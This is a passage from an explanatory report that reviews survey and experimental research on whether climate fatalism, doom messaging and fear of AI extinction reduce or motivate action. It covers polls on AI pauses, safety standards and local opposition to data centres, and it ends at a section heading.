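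Having children is harder to treat this way because the child bears most of the risk. With a 1% yearly risk, a baby born today would have an 83% chance of reaching 18 and a 45% chance of reaching 80, again ignoring other causes of death. People who agree on the probability of extinction could still disagree about whether a life with those prospects is worth starting.

Education brings its benefits much sooner than a pension does. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, humanity has a 97% chance of surviving the three years a student needs to finish a degree. Extinction risk would justify leaving only if the student believed it was far higher over the next few years, or had something more urgent to do with the time.

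## Does fatalism about climate change reduce climate action?

People who think climate change is unstoppable tend to do less about it, while people who worry about it tend to do more. But nearly all the evidence comes from studies that surveyed each person only once, and researchers have studied worry much more than fatalism.

### Worry, annoyance and eco-paralysis

In the autumn of 2024, Brianne Suldovsky of Portland State University and her colleagues asked 1,603 Americans aged 13 to 22 how they felt about climate change and what they were willing to do about it. Gajbhiye reports in *Young people worry about climate change, so what holds them back* that the more worried they were, the more willing they said they were to act. Worry predicted willingness better than anything else in the survey. The link was stronger for collective actions, such as signing a petition or volunteering for a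 climate organisation, than for everyday ones such as recycling.

The more worried young people also scored higher on eco-paralysis. Suldovsky's team measured this with 11 statements, including one about feeling "so overwhelmed that I can't do anything anymore". The two results are compatible because a high score doesn't mean that a person does nothing. Someone can feel overwhelmed, or doubt that a petition will achieve anything, and still be willing to sign it.

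The best predictor of eco-paralysis was "climate contempt", not worry. Sustainability Online's *Climate anxiety can drive some to take action, while others freeze* (2026) defines climate contempt as annoyance about the level of concern or panic over climate change. The researchers measured it with four statements, such as "I am bored of hearing about climate change". Young people who agreed with these were less willing to take everyday or collective steps, and they tended to be somewhat less worried.

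Annoyed teenagers who agree that they can't do anything may have felt helpless for so long that they no longer want to hear about the subject. That would fit Kim Witte's theory that people who see no remedy try to control their fear instead of the danger. Or they may think the problem is exaggerated and see no reason to act. Some people also agree with almost any statement in a survey, which could make both worry and annoyance look more closely linked to paralysis than they are.

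Petrescu-Mag, Petrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change boredom*, similarly found in a representative survey of Romanians that people who were more bored with climate change had less intention of acting on it. The researchers suggest that hearing the same messages repeatedly tires people, and that some lose interest to escape anxiety or helplessness. If so, some of the bored respondents were once worried, but a survey would have to follow people over time to show this.

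Learning about climate change from social media was not linked to willingness or paralysis among Suldovsky's respondents. Those who had learned more from the news were more willing to join collective efforts. The social media result is some evidence against blaming social media for paralysis, but the survey measured only how much people had learned there, so it didn't distinguish a hopeful video about solar panels from a prediction of human extinction.

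### Does severe anxiety turn into paralysis?

A popular theory is that people take more action as their anxiety rises, until it becomes so severe that it paralyses them.

Spitzer describes three studies that looked for this pattern among adolescents. In all three, those with more climate anxiety tended to do slightly more for the environment. In one, a curve fitted the answers better than a straight line, but in the other two it mostly didn't, and there was little sign of paralysis among the most anxious. However, the adolescents' anxiety was generally low to moderate, so there may have been too few severely anxious ones to detect a fall in action.

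According to University of Oregon's *UO research shows how climate anxiety can catalyze activism*, a survey of 440 students found that those with more climate anxiety had stronger intentions to donate, protest or join environmental organisations, but only up to a certain level. Above that level, they tended to disengage. The survey asked about symptoms such as difficulty concentrating, which few people in most surveys report often, so this disengagement may depend on the answers of a small number of students.

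Other results are just as mixed. Leite, Lopes and Pereira (2023), in *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair*, cite earlier research that found no link between climate anxiety and behaviour. In their own Portuguese survey, anxiety explained people's behaviour better than hope, despair or perceptions of climate change did. Ordinary climate anxiety usually seems to go with slightly more action. Severe anxiety may well paralyse some people, but the evidence for this is weak.

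### The belief that climate change is unstoppable

A person can be very anxious without being a fatalist, so these studies don't show the effects of fatalism. Mayer and Smith (2019) provide the most direct evidence in *Unstoppable climate change?*, which analyses two surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. They define "climate fatalism" as the belief that climate change is unstoppable, along with a related sense of being unable to make an impact. They examined how this belief related to whether people had changed their behaviour because of climate change and whether they would pay to address it.

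People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and more willing to pay. People who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay. Believing it was unstoppable also changed how closely people's sense of danger was linked to their response. Mayer and Smith suggest that fatalism might stop even concerned people from acting, and they advise communicators to describe climate change as difficult but solvable.

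The number of countries makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to American politics. But people might call climate change unstoppable for different reasons. Ben, the imaginary fatalist who thinks extinction is 70% likely whatever people do, would call it that. So might someone who thinks the warming is natural and harmless, and who has no reason to pay for a solution. Another person might only mean that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C, which the UN Environment Programme also says, and still believe that cutting emissions would prevent a great deal of suffering.

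The three would respond to different arguments. If many of the people who called climate change unstoppable thought it was natural, part of the apparent effect of fatalism may come from doubt about climate science. Asking whether it is "too late" to act on climate change would have the same problem unless the question specified what it was too late to achieve.

### How anxiety could both encourage and discourage action

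In *How Can Climate Change Anxiety Induce Both Pro-Environmental Behaviours and Eco-Paralysis?* (2023), Innocenti, Santarelli and colleagues proposed that climate anxiety encourages people to act but also lowers their self-efficacy, which discourages action. They tested this with a mediation analysis of data from 394 adults in Italy.

A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. If coffee makes people sleep badly, and bad sleep makes them irritable, then sleep is a mediator between coffee and irritability. Coffee might also directly make people less irritable. A mediation analysis estimates the effect through sleep separately from the direct effect, and one can increase irritability while the other reduces it.

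Here the supposed cause was climate anxiety, measured by questions about symptoms such as trouble concentrating. The mediator was general self-efficacy, a person's confidence in handling difficult situations in everyday life, scored from 10 to 40. The outcome was how often people did things to protect the environment, scored from 19 to 95. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers estimated three links:

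- With each extra point of climate anxiety, self-efficacy was 0.324 points lower.
- With each extra point of self-efficacy, the behaviour score was 0.53 points higher.
- With each extra point of climate anxiety, the behaviour score was 1.49 points higher among people with the same self-efficacy.

The indirect effect is the product of the first two figures, −0.324 × 0.53, or about −0.17. Adding the direct effect of 1.49 gives a total effect of 1.32. If one person scored ten points higher than another on climate anxiety, the model would predict a behaviour score about 13 points higher, because the direct effect would add about 15 points and the effect through self-efficacy would subtract just under 2.

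The negative effect is statistically significant, but the positive one is nearly nine times as large. Innocenti and colleagues inferred eco-paralysis from the negative effect because they knew of no scale for measuring it at the time. But their model predicts that anxious people do more overall, so the negative effect isn't evidence that anxiety paralyses them. At most, it suggests that they would do even more if they were more confident.

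The participants weren't typical of Italy, since the researchers started with people linked to the University of Florence and asked them to recruit others. General self-efficacy is also different from a belief about the climate. Someone might be very good at handling problems at work and at home and still think nothing can stop climate change.

### When does worry lead to action?

Response efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce the danger, is closer to the opposite of fatalism. Gregersen and colleagues tested whether it is a moderator, meaning something that strengthens or weakens the link between two other things. For example, how much an evening espresso disrupts someone's sleep might depend on how much coffee they usually drink. Their habit would be a mediator if the espresso changed it and that change affected their sleep.

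Gregersen and colleagues used face-to-face interviews with 44,387 people in 23 mostly European countries in 2016 and 2017. People said how often they reduced their energy use, such as by switching off appliances or walking short distances, and how likely they would be to choose one of the most energy-efficient models if they bought a large appliance.

People who worried more about climate change saved energy more often. This link was stronger among those who thought their own energy savings would help reduce climate change, and among those who thought savings by large numbers of people would. Only the belief about large numbers of people similarly strengthened the link between worry and choosing an efficient appliance. These results fit the idea that worry gives people a reason to act only when they think the action will work. But with more than 44,000 respondents, even a very small difference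 can be statistically significant, so the results don't show that these beliefs change behaviour much.

The simple correlations are all modest. They also show how worry is related to the various beliefs about efficacy.

| Answer | Link with everyday energy saving | Link with choosing an efficient appliance | Link with worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am worried about climate change | 0.23 | 0.21 | |
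| I could use less energy than I do now | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Using less energy myself would help | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Large numbers of people will use less | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| It would help if large numbers of people used less | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

People who worried about climate change were more likely than others to believe that saving energy would help. So worry doesn't usually come with fatalism, and if anything, worried people tend to be less fatalistic. The correlation may partly reflect people who doubt that humans cause climate change, because they have less reason to worry about emissions or to think that cutting them would help.

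The survey also asked how good or bad the effects of climate change would be for people across the world. This was its closest measure of a doom belief, although "extremely bad" could mean something far short of extinction. People who expected worse effects were hardly any less likely to think their own energy savings would help (a correlation of −0.04), and very slightly more likely to think that savings by large numbers of people would (0.07). Among these respondents, expecting terrible effects was almost unrelated to thinking that action was useless. Many of them seem to resemble Amina, the imaginary pessimist who thinks fast emissions cuts would greatly reduce the danger.

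However, people who expected worse effects were more doubtful that large numbers of people would actually save energy (−0.16). They seem to have been more pessimistic about what other people would do than about what could be done. These doubts were only weakly related to people's own habits (correlations of 0.07 and 0.05 in the table).

### Recycling, voting and activism

Fatalism probably affects some kinds of climate action more than others. People have many reasons to switch off the lights, including the electricity bill, and a teenager may recycle because their parents do. Someone who spends one evening a week at a campaign meeting gives up much more, and has less reason to continue if they decide that the campaign can't achieve anything.

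The research on adolescents that Spitzer describes fits this. Believing that action could still make a difference changed the link between climate anxiety and public behaviour such as activism, but not the link with private behaviour such as recycling. If that is right, surveys about household habits will tend to miss the main effect of fatalism. They would also understate its harm, because governments and companies decide how most energy is produced, and activism can influence them in a way that recycling can't.

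Believing that humanity is doomed seems compatible with planning to support climate action. In the 2023 survey by Lewandowski and colleagues of Americans aged 16 to 25, 62.9% agreed that humanity is doomed and 72.8% planned to vote for candidates who support ambitious climate policies, according to Common Dreams' *73% of Young US Voters Eager to Support Candidates*. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 35.7% were in both groups, because the figures add up to 135.7%. That is at least 57% of those who thought humanity was doomed.

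The same calculation works for other plans.

| Plan | Share of all respondents | Minimum share of those who said humanity is doomed |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for candidates with ambitious climate policies | 72.8% | 57% |
| Reduce their own or their family's contribution to climate change | 68.2% | 49% |
| Join or support a climate advocacy group | 61.4% | 39% |

These shares are minimums, and the true ones may be much higher. Many young people who say humanity is doomed don't seem to think action is pointless. But the figures don't show whether they are more or less likely to act than people who think humanity will be fine, and those who say they plan to join a group may not do so.

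Some people who expect collapse may favour more drastic action. In January 2024, Holly Jean Buck, Janet Yang and Prerna Shah surveyed 1,400 American adults about "climate doom", their term for the belief that climate change will make society, politics and the economy break down. University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) reports that people with this belief were more supportive of radical actions such as sabotage, threatening company bosses or hacking fossil fuel infrastructure, while people who were only distressed about climate change were not. Neither doom nor distress was linked to support for authoritarian policies such as population control.

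Supporting sabotage in a survey is very different from committing it, and many people who want less climate change wouldn't call threats against company bosses climate action. But the finding fits poorly with the idea that expecting catastrophe makes people passive. Someone who believed that nothing could change the outcome would have little practical reason to support sabotage, though they might still support it out of anger. Buck and her colleagues nevertheless warn that a collective sense of doom could hinder climate action.

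### Is fatalism a cause or an excuse?

Suppose a man flies abroad four times a year and knows that flying contributes to climate change. He could fly less, or he could decide that his flights make no difference, which is easier and more pleasant. In a survey he would appear as a fatalist who does little for the climate, but his habits would explain his fatalism rather than the other way round.

Petrescu-Mag and colleagues describe this as a response to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and behaviour don't match. Some people reduce it by playing down the effects of what they do. Nobody knows how much of the link between fatalism and inaction this explains. If it explains much of it, persuading people that climate change is solvable may do less good than Mayer and Smith hope, because those who want an excuse can find another one.

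Action may also make people feel more capable. Innocenti and colleagues recommend that therapists help anxious patients take environmental action because acting builds self-efficacy. They may be right, but in their analysis they assume that self-efficacy leads to action. If each increases the other, their figure of 0.53 combines the two effects, and the effect of self-efficacy on behaviour would be smaller than that figure.

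Depression or political views could also produce these results by affecting both what people believe about the climate and what they are willing to do about it.

Most of the surveys also relied on self-reports. Suldovsky's team measured intentions, and Gregersen and colleagues asked people to judge their own energy use. People who are proud of being green may overstate both their worry and their good habits, which would make the two look more closely connected than they are. Suldovsky's team has called for experiments that compare different climate messages and record what young people then do.

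### Has doomism replaced denial as the main obstacle?

Some campaigners and commentators say that "doomism", the insistence that climate catastrophe is inevitable, is now a bigger obstacle to climate action than denial. This would be true only if fatalism reduces action and is common or influential enough to reduce it more than denial does.

Writers often state the first part with more confidence than the evidence allows. In *The Curse of Climate Anxiety*, an opinion article, the clinical social worker Alysha Tagert argues that fear-based climate messages lead to paralysis rather than lasting action. She cites research on helplessness and a study linking constant exposure to bad news with despair and distrust. Neither measured climate action. In the surveys that covered action, people who worried more usually said they did more or were willing to do more. Tagert may still be right about some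 of her patients, and a belief that nothing can be done is more likely to cause paralysis than fear alone.

It is hard to find out how common fatalism is. Watt found that powerlessness was one of the most common feelings among American undergraduates, but a student can feel powerless and still think that governments could solve the problem. Vercammen, Wray and colleagues (2025) found that most young Americans had moderate climate distress and were neutral to slightly positive about their ability to make a difference. In the European survey, people rated the chance that energy savings by large numbers of people would reduce climate change at 5.5 out of 10 on average, and the chance that their own savings would help at 4.4.

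These answers suggest that many people have doubts but few are complete fatalists, though averages can hide a sizeable minority who are. Pollsters could measure fatalism more directly by asking people how likely a climate catastrophe is with and without fast emissions cuts.

Mild concern may be a more common obstacle to climate action than despair, because people who are a little worried and have other priorities may do as little as fatalists. Sacred Heart University's *2026 SHU Nationwide Youth Interest and Activation Study* (2026) found that about two thirds of young Americans were worried about climate change but far fewer were very worried. The share with the highest level of concern hadn't grown in the past year, and reported eco-anxiety had fallen slightly.

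ScheerPost's *The most dangerous climate argument today isn't denial, it's delay* (2026) argues that denial has regained political strength in the United States, where members of the current administration have had dealings with climate denial networks and rolled back environmental protections. Denial now exists alongside delay, in which people accept that the climate is changing but say that someone else should act or that there is no hurry. A few officials who think this way can block a policy that millions of people want, while it would take despair among a great many private citizens to have the same effect.

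So the claim that doomism has replaced denial looks wrong, at least in the United States. Fatalism could still do damage out of proportion to the number of fatalists, because it may stop people who would otherwise have campaigned, including committed organisers. None of these surveys followed activists to see how many quit because they had lost hope rather than because they were tired, busy or short of money.

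## Do people who expect catastrophe from AI try to prevent it?

Most Americans who are concerned that AI could threaten human survival also want independent safety standards for AI companies. It is much harder to tell whether they do anything to get such standards adopted, because polls mostly record opinions. Some research on beliefs about the end of the world helps a little, although it covers many dangers besides AI.

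### Does expecting the end make people passive?

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people's beliefs about the end of the world predict how they respond to global risks. It reports six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main survey, conducted in mid-2025, of 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

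Respondents answered 25 questions covering the five dimensions of belief listed in the first section. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in the 2030s would score high on closeness and human causes and low on divine causes. They would presumably think the end was bad, but they could score high or low on personal control.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. According to DW, the environmental risks included failure to limit climate change, and the technological risks included AI and disinformation. People said how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton lists three such actions: spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem (roughly $3 trillion a year), imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing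 the government and social order.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* adds the result on personal control.

| Belief about the end of the world | What people who held it more strongly tended to do |
|---|---|
| It is near | See the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
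| Humans will cause it | See the risk as more severe |
| Divine forces will cause it | Support extreme action less |
| I have some control over it | Support extreme action more |
| It will ultimately be good | Tolerate more risk, but also support extreme action more |

Felton and UC Irvine also link belief in human causes to more support for extreme action, while Petrova mentions only the link with severity. The last result in the table puzzled the researchers, since people who welcome the end have no obvious reason to prevent it.

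These results are evidence against the idea that anyone who expects the end soon will stop caring about the future. They resemble Holly Jean Buck's finding that people who believed in "climate doom" supported radical action more strongly. The belief in divine causes looks more like fatalism, because somebody who thinks God has decided the outcome has little reason to spend trillions of dollars trying to change it. An atheist who thinks nobody can control advanced AI might respond the same way, but we can't tell from the survey's questions about God.

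Billet also says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That may be true of some young people, but his survey didn't find this among people who expect the end soon. The survey measured support for government action, though, and a person can support that while feeling too hopeless to do anything personally.

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate. These are fairly large effects for a survey of attitudes, though most of the differences are unexplained. The article gives no such figure for extreme action, the response that matters most here. It contrasts the 15% and 16% with less than 6% for political conservatism. But the 6%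 is for differences in beliefs about the end, so the comparison doesn't show that those beliefs affect people's responses more than politics does.

The researchers randomly assigned which risk each person considered, but they couldn't assign people's beliefs about the end of the world, so the links between belief and response are correlations. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, but another factor could still explain them.

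The main results also combine all five kinds of risk. If the groups were about equal in size, only about 280 people considered technological risks, and some of them may have had fake news in mind rather than extinction. We can't conclude that people who expect an AI catastrophe respond the same way as people who expect a climate catastrophe.

Support for extreme action is also a poor measure of willingness to help. Someone who wants strict safety tests for AI, and would spend every weekend campaigning for them, could sensibly reject martial law, a revolution and a $3 trillion budget.

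### Bleak expectations and ordinary politics

Avery Goods, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, found that people with the bleakest expectations were less interested in ordinary politics. Goods surveyed 2,053 Americans online in April 2024 and describes the results on the university's CPS Blog. Goods used five questions to measure an "apocalyptic mindset", the belief that America's future is bleak and uncontrollable. The questions included how bright or dark the future would be and how possible it would be to overcome America's problems.

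Goods divided people into three groups by score, and average motivation to vote in the 2024 presidential election was about 10% lower in the group with the highest scores. People with higher scores were also less likely to have done, or to plan to do, things such as attending rallies, donating to a campaign or talking to others about voting. The mindset predicted such participation more strongly than education or age did, and about as strongly as income, though in the opposite direction.

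Goods and Billet measured different beliefs, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A high score on Goods's scale requires both pessimism and a sense that the problems can't be solved. Amina, the imaginary pessimist who thinks fast emissions cuts would greatly reduce the danger, would answer the question about the future gloomily but the one about overcoming problems more hopefully. Ben, the fatalist, would answer both gloomily. Goods's results may therefore apply more to people like Ben.

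The two researchers also asked about different actions. A person who has given up on elections might not vote but still tell a researcher that somebody should overthrow the government.

Goods warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who think the future is hopeless withdraw from the politics that might improve it. That is plausible, but most respondents were very or extremely motivated to vote, and the survey didn't measure whether they did. The survey was also about America's future in general, so many of the people with high scores may never have thought about extinction from AI.

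An older survey did ask about extinction. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley questioned more than 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for a study published in 2015. As Randle, in *Many fear the worst for humanity*, reports, 24% put the chance of humans being wiped out within a century at 50% or more. The survey also asked whether people agreed with three statements, each of which the researchers treated as a type of response to global threats:

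- 78% agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future, which the researchers called activism.
- 48% agreed that people should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones because the outlook for the world is so bleak, which they called nihilism.
- 36% agreed that we are facing a final conflict between good and evil, which they called fundamentalism.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because people could agree with several statements. At least 26% of the sample must have agreed with both the activist and the nihilist statements. That is more than half of those the researchers counted as nihilists, so many people who wanted to look after their families also wanted to change the world.

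The totals don't show whether people who expect extinction are mostly activists, even though most people agreed with the activist statement. In theory, nearly all of the 24% who thought extinction at least as likely as not could be among the 22% who didn't agree with it. That would be surprising, but only a breakdown of the answers could rule it out. People can also agree that "we need to transform" our way of life without doing anything about it, so agreement is weak evidence of activism.

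### Fear of AI and support for a pause

In Politico's American poll of September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. So at least 15% of Americans saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't support a pause.

The published totals don't show whether the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity supported a pause. Few of them would want one if they were fatalists, and nearly all of them should if they thought people could still prevent the disaster. Either is possible, because 48% overall supported a pause and 52% didn't, and each group is large enough to contain the whole 17%.

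For larger groups, the totals do set a minimum for how many people belong to both. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If both questions went to the same people, at least 59% of the sample were concerned and supported standards, which is at least 81% of those who were concerned. The table shows the same calculation for Politico's poll and for a 2023 poll by YouGov for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI, as reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

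| Poll | Shared the fear | Supported the policy | Possible support among those who shared the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023: AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence; slow development | about 75% | 72% | 63% to 96% |
| Politico, September 2026: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity; pause development | 63% | 48% | 17% to 76% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026: concerned about a threat to human survival; independent safety standards | 73% | 86% | 81% to 100% |

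In the YouGov and Quinnipiac polls, most people who feared AI also wanted something done about it. Complete fatalists would have little reason to want this unless they also cared about lesser harms such as fraud, so the polls are some evidence that most people who fear AI are not fatalists. But both polls described the fear mildly. Someone who thinks AI "could eventually" threaten humanity may put the chance at 1%, so the polls are weak evidence about people who think catastrophe is likely.

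The polls also don't show that people support these policies because they fear extinction. By the same arithmetic, among the people in Quinnipiac's poll who weren't concerned about human survival, at least 48% must have supported safety standards too. They could have been thinking of jobs, children or fraud.

Political views influence what people want to do about the danger. In Politico's poll, the left and the right were equally likely to say that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% on the right. Part of this gap may exist because people on the left were more likely to see a significant risk (26% compared with 17%). Attitudes to regulation may explain another part, since a conservative who fears AI may also fear what the government would do with the power to stop it.

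Politico asked similar questions in six countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report. In every country, more than half of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. So fear of AI is somewhat more common than support for a pause outside America too.

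However, people who chose a pause were also agreeing that AI is good enough already. That would appeal to someone who is tired of new technology, while someone who fears AI but hopes it will cure their disease might choose to continue. CBS News reported in the same week that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and people with that view have no obvious answer to a question about a pause.

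### Does "inevitable" mean "hopeless"?

People who believe that AI is inevitable may only mean that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever anyone does. They can believe this without being fatalistic about extinction if they think that what happens next depends on how carefully it is built.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build AI more capable than any human by 2050, whether or not people campaign against it. She thinks this AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if its developers were careless, and a 5% chance if they followed strict safety rules. Her estimate of the chance of extinction from such AI is therefore 0.9 × 20%, or 18%, without the rules and 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%, with them. She is completely fatalistic about whether the technology arrives, but she has a strong reason to campaign for safety rules.

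Her neighbour thinks such an AI would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, however careful its developers were. But he also thinks a treaty would cut the chance of anyone building it from 90% to 30%. With the treaty, his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone falls from 81% to 27%, so he has strong reason to support a ban and very little reason to support safety rules.

A pollster who asked only about a pause would probably count the neighbour as a supporter and the woman as an opponent, and might take her for a fatalist. Some of the people in Politico's poll who saw a risk but didn't want a pause may share her view.

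Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he could do nothing to control AI, also told the Los Angeles Times that AI is "going to evolve" and that he didn't know where it would land. He seems to think AI will keep developing whatever he does, but he isn't sure it will end badly. This differs from Ben's position on climate change, although both men might describe themselves as powerless.

Competition between countries is a common reason for thinking AI is inevitable. If Americans expect China to build it anyway, a pause in the United States may look pointless or even dangerous. In polls, however, many people seem willing to hold back even if their rivals don't. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Digi24 reports that majorities in several of the countries Politico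 surveyed would accept falling behind others if that meant developing AI more responsibly. In the Los Angeles Times report, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, criticised the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

Believing that AI is inevitable can help make it so. If two governments each expect the other to develop it, both have a reason to develop it too, and each will then see its prediction confirmed. An agreement that both could verify might change this, but neither will negotiate one if it is sure the other will cheat.

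The same belief could lead people to opposite career choices. A young engineer who thinks that powerful AI is coming regardless might join a leading company to make it safer, or might stay away, deciding that one more engineer would only speed things up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed his warning, leads alignment research there. Both are unusually well placed, so their choices are weak evidence of what a frightened student or accountant would do.

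### What can an ordinary person do?

Ordinary people can slightly reduce their own emissions, but they have no equivalent way to make AI safer. Someone who stops using chatbots only slightly reduces a company's revenue.

The political options are more alike, since people can vote, write to their representatives, join a campaign or give money in both cases. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September 2026 that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Quinnipiac's Tim Malloy, quoted in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), described the choice as one between a candidate who wants guardrails and one who wants to press ahead. It is easier to prefer the cautious candidate when nothing else distinguishes the two than in a real election, where candidates also have policies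 on taxes, health care and abortion.

Voters who do care about the risk can support politicians who want to restrict AI. The Blaze reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen calling for mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing.

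But it isn't obvious whom a worried person should try to persuade. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% said state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Climate campaigners also deal with several levels of government, but they have had decades to work out which one sets the rules for cars, power stations or buildings.

The clearest local opportunity to act is a dispute over a data centre, a large building full of computers that companies use to train and run AI systems. In a September 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 65% opposed building one in their community and 11% supported it. Nearly half of all respondents strongly opposed it. Even Republicans opposed it by 52% to 18%. WSHU reports that leaders in Connecticut and New York have spoken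 out against data centres or approved moratoriums on them.

So people can resist AI when a data centre is planned for their town and they know which officials to contact. But respondents to the UMass survey mostly gave reasons related to natural resources, land, local disruption and utility bills. Some mentioned distrust of AI and the industry, which might include fear of extinction. Residents who block a data centre because it would be noisy aren't necessarily trying to prevent extinction, and the company may build it in the next county instead. Widespread local opposition could still slow AI development by making it more expensive, whatever the residents' motives.

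### Fatalism, low priority or lack of opportunity?

People who say that AI will probably cause extinction might do nothing about it for at least three reasons. They might think nothing would help, care more about other things, or want to help but not know how.

The explanation with the most direct support is that people give AI low priority. In the survey of registered voters that Jain described, a quarter of voters called extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their two most important issues. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll suggests that even when people think about AI, extinction is rarely their main concern. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the smallest share for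 any of the dangers it lists.

Another possible reason for inaction is that many people like using AI. In the same poll, half of Americans said it was good for them personally, although 57% thought it was bad for society. A person who relies on a chatbot at work may support regulating AI but be reluctant to boycott it.

Lack of opportunity is also a plausible explanation, and the disputes over data centres fit it fairly well. The strong opposition to data centres would be surprising if fear of AI had left people generally passive. But this evidence is indirect, because the people who object to data centres may not be those who expect extinction. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had offered people who fear extinction an easy way to help and counted how many took it.

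Results cited as evidence of fatalism often have another explanation. CBS News (2026) found in May that two thirds of Americans thought government policy certainly or probably wouldn't ensure that AI is used appropriately. Many of them may feel helpless, but expecting a government to fail isn't strictly fatalism, and they could still work to elect a better one.

Some people who expect AI to end humanity are surely fatalists, and the 17% who call it almost certain may include many of them. But the high support for regulation suggests that fatalism is not the usual response among the much larger number who are merely worried. The evidence is too thin to say more with confidence. Opinion polls record what people want others to do, while Billet's survey combined AI with other dangers and Goods's wasn't about AI at all. To separate the three explanations, researchers could ask people how likely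 extinction is with and without strict rules on AI, then invite them to email their representative and record who does.

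## What do messages of doom, danger and hope do to people who hear them?

Frightening messages about climate change make people more willing to share information about it, but they don't seem to make people work harder to limit climate change. Warnings about extinction from AI make the danger seem more real, but researchers have mostly measured people's opinions and not what they did next. Much of this evidence comes from experiments, most of which test the effect of only a few minutes of reading.

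Communicators have long disagreed about whether to use fear, and *Can you picture it* (Troy, 2025) describes the two sides. Some scholars think frightening messages make climate change seem insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless. Others think people become complacent if they hear too little about the threat.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested both ideas at once. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 climate messages and exercises or to a control text, a passage from *Great Expectations*.

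One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message. Participants first rated their feelings about climate change, such as hope, anxiety and helplessness. They then read, alongside pictures, that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that people who mainly feared melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime. Afterwards they rated their feelings again.

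The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants rated statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity" and said how much they supported nine climate policies. Those who used social media said whether they would share a tip about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, everyone could have real trees planted by doing a dull task, which was to search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They earned one tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

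| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message | Best result from any of the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Little or no increase on average | 2.3 points higher |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Little or no increase on average, and a fall among people with low to moderate belief | 2.6 points higher |
| Willingness to share the tip | 12.1% higher | 12.1% higher |
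| Trees planted (0 to 8) | Apparently lower | No better than the control text |

The gloomy message increased sharing more than any other message did, by clearly more than chance would explain (the plausible range was 9.8% to 14.6%). Describing recent disasters in people's own region increased belief the most. Writing a letter for a young child to read as an adult, in about 2055, increased policy support the most.

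Although the average for policy support doesn't show it, the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change. These people were a minority, since average belief was about 86 out of 100, but they are the ones campaigners most need to persuade. An older finding by Robb Willer and a colleague, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, may help to explain this. They found that dire warnings threaten people's sense that the world is safe and fair, and that some respond by doubting the evidence. This isn't a complete explanation, because in the 63-country experiment the gloomy message made even sceptics more willing to share the tip.

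### Why would people share more and plant less?

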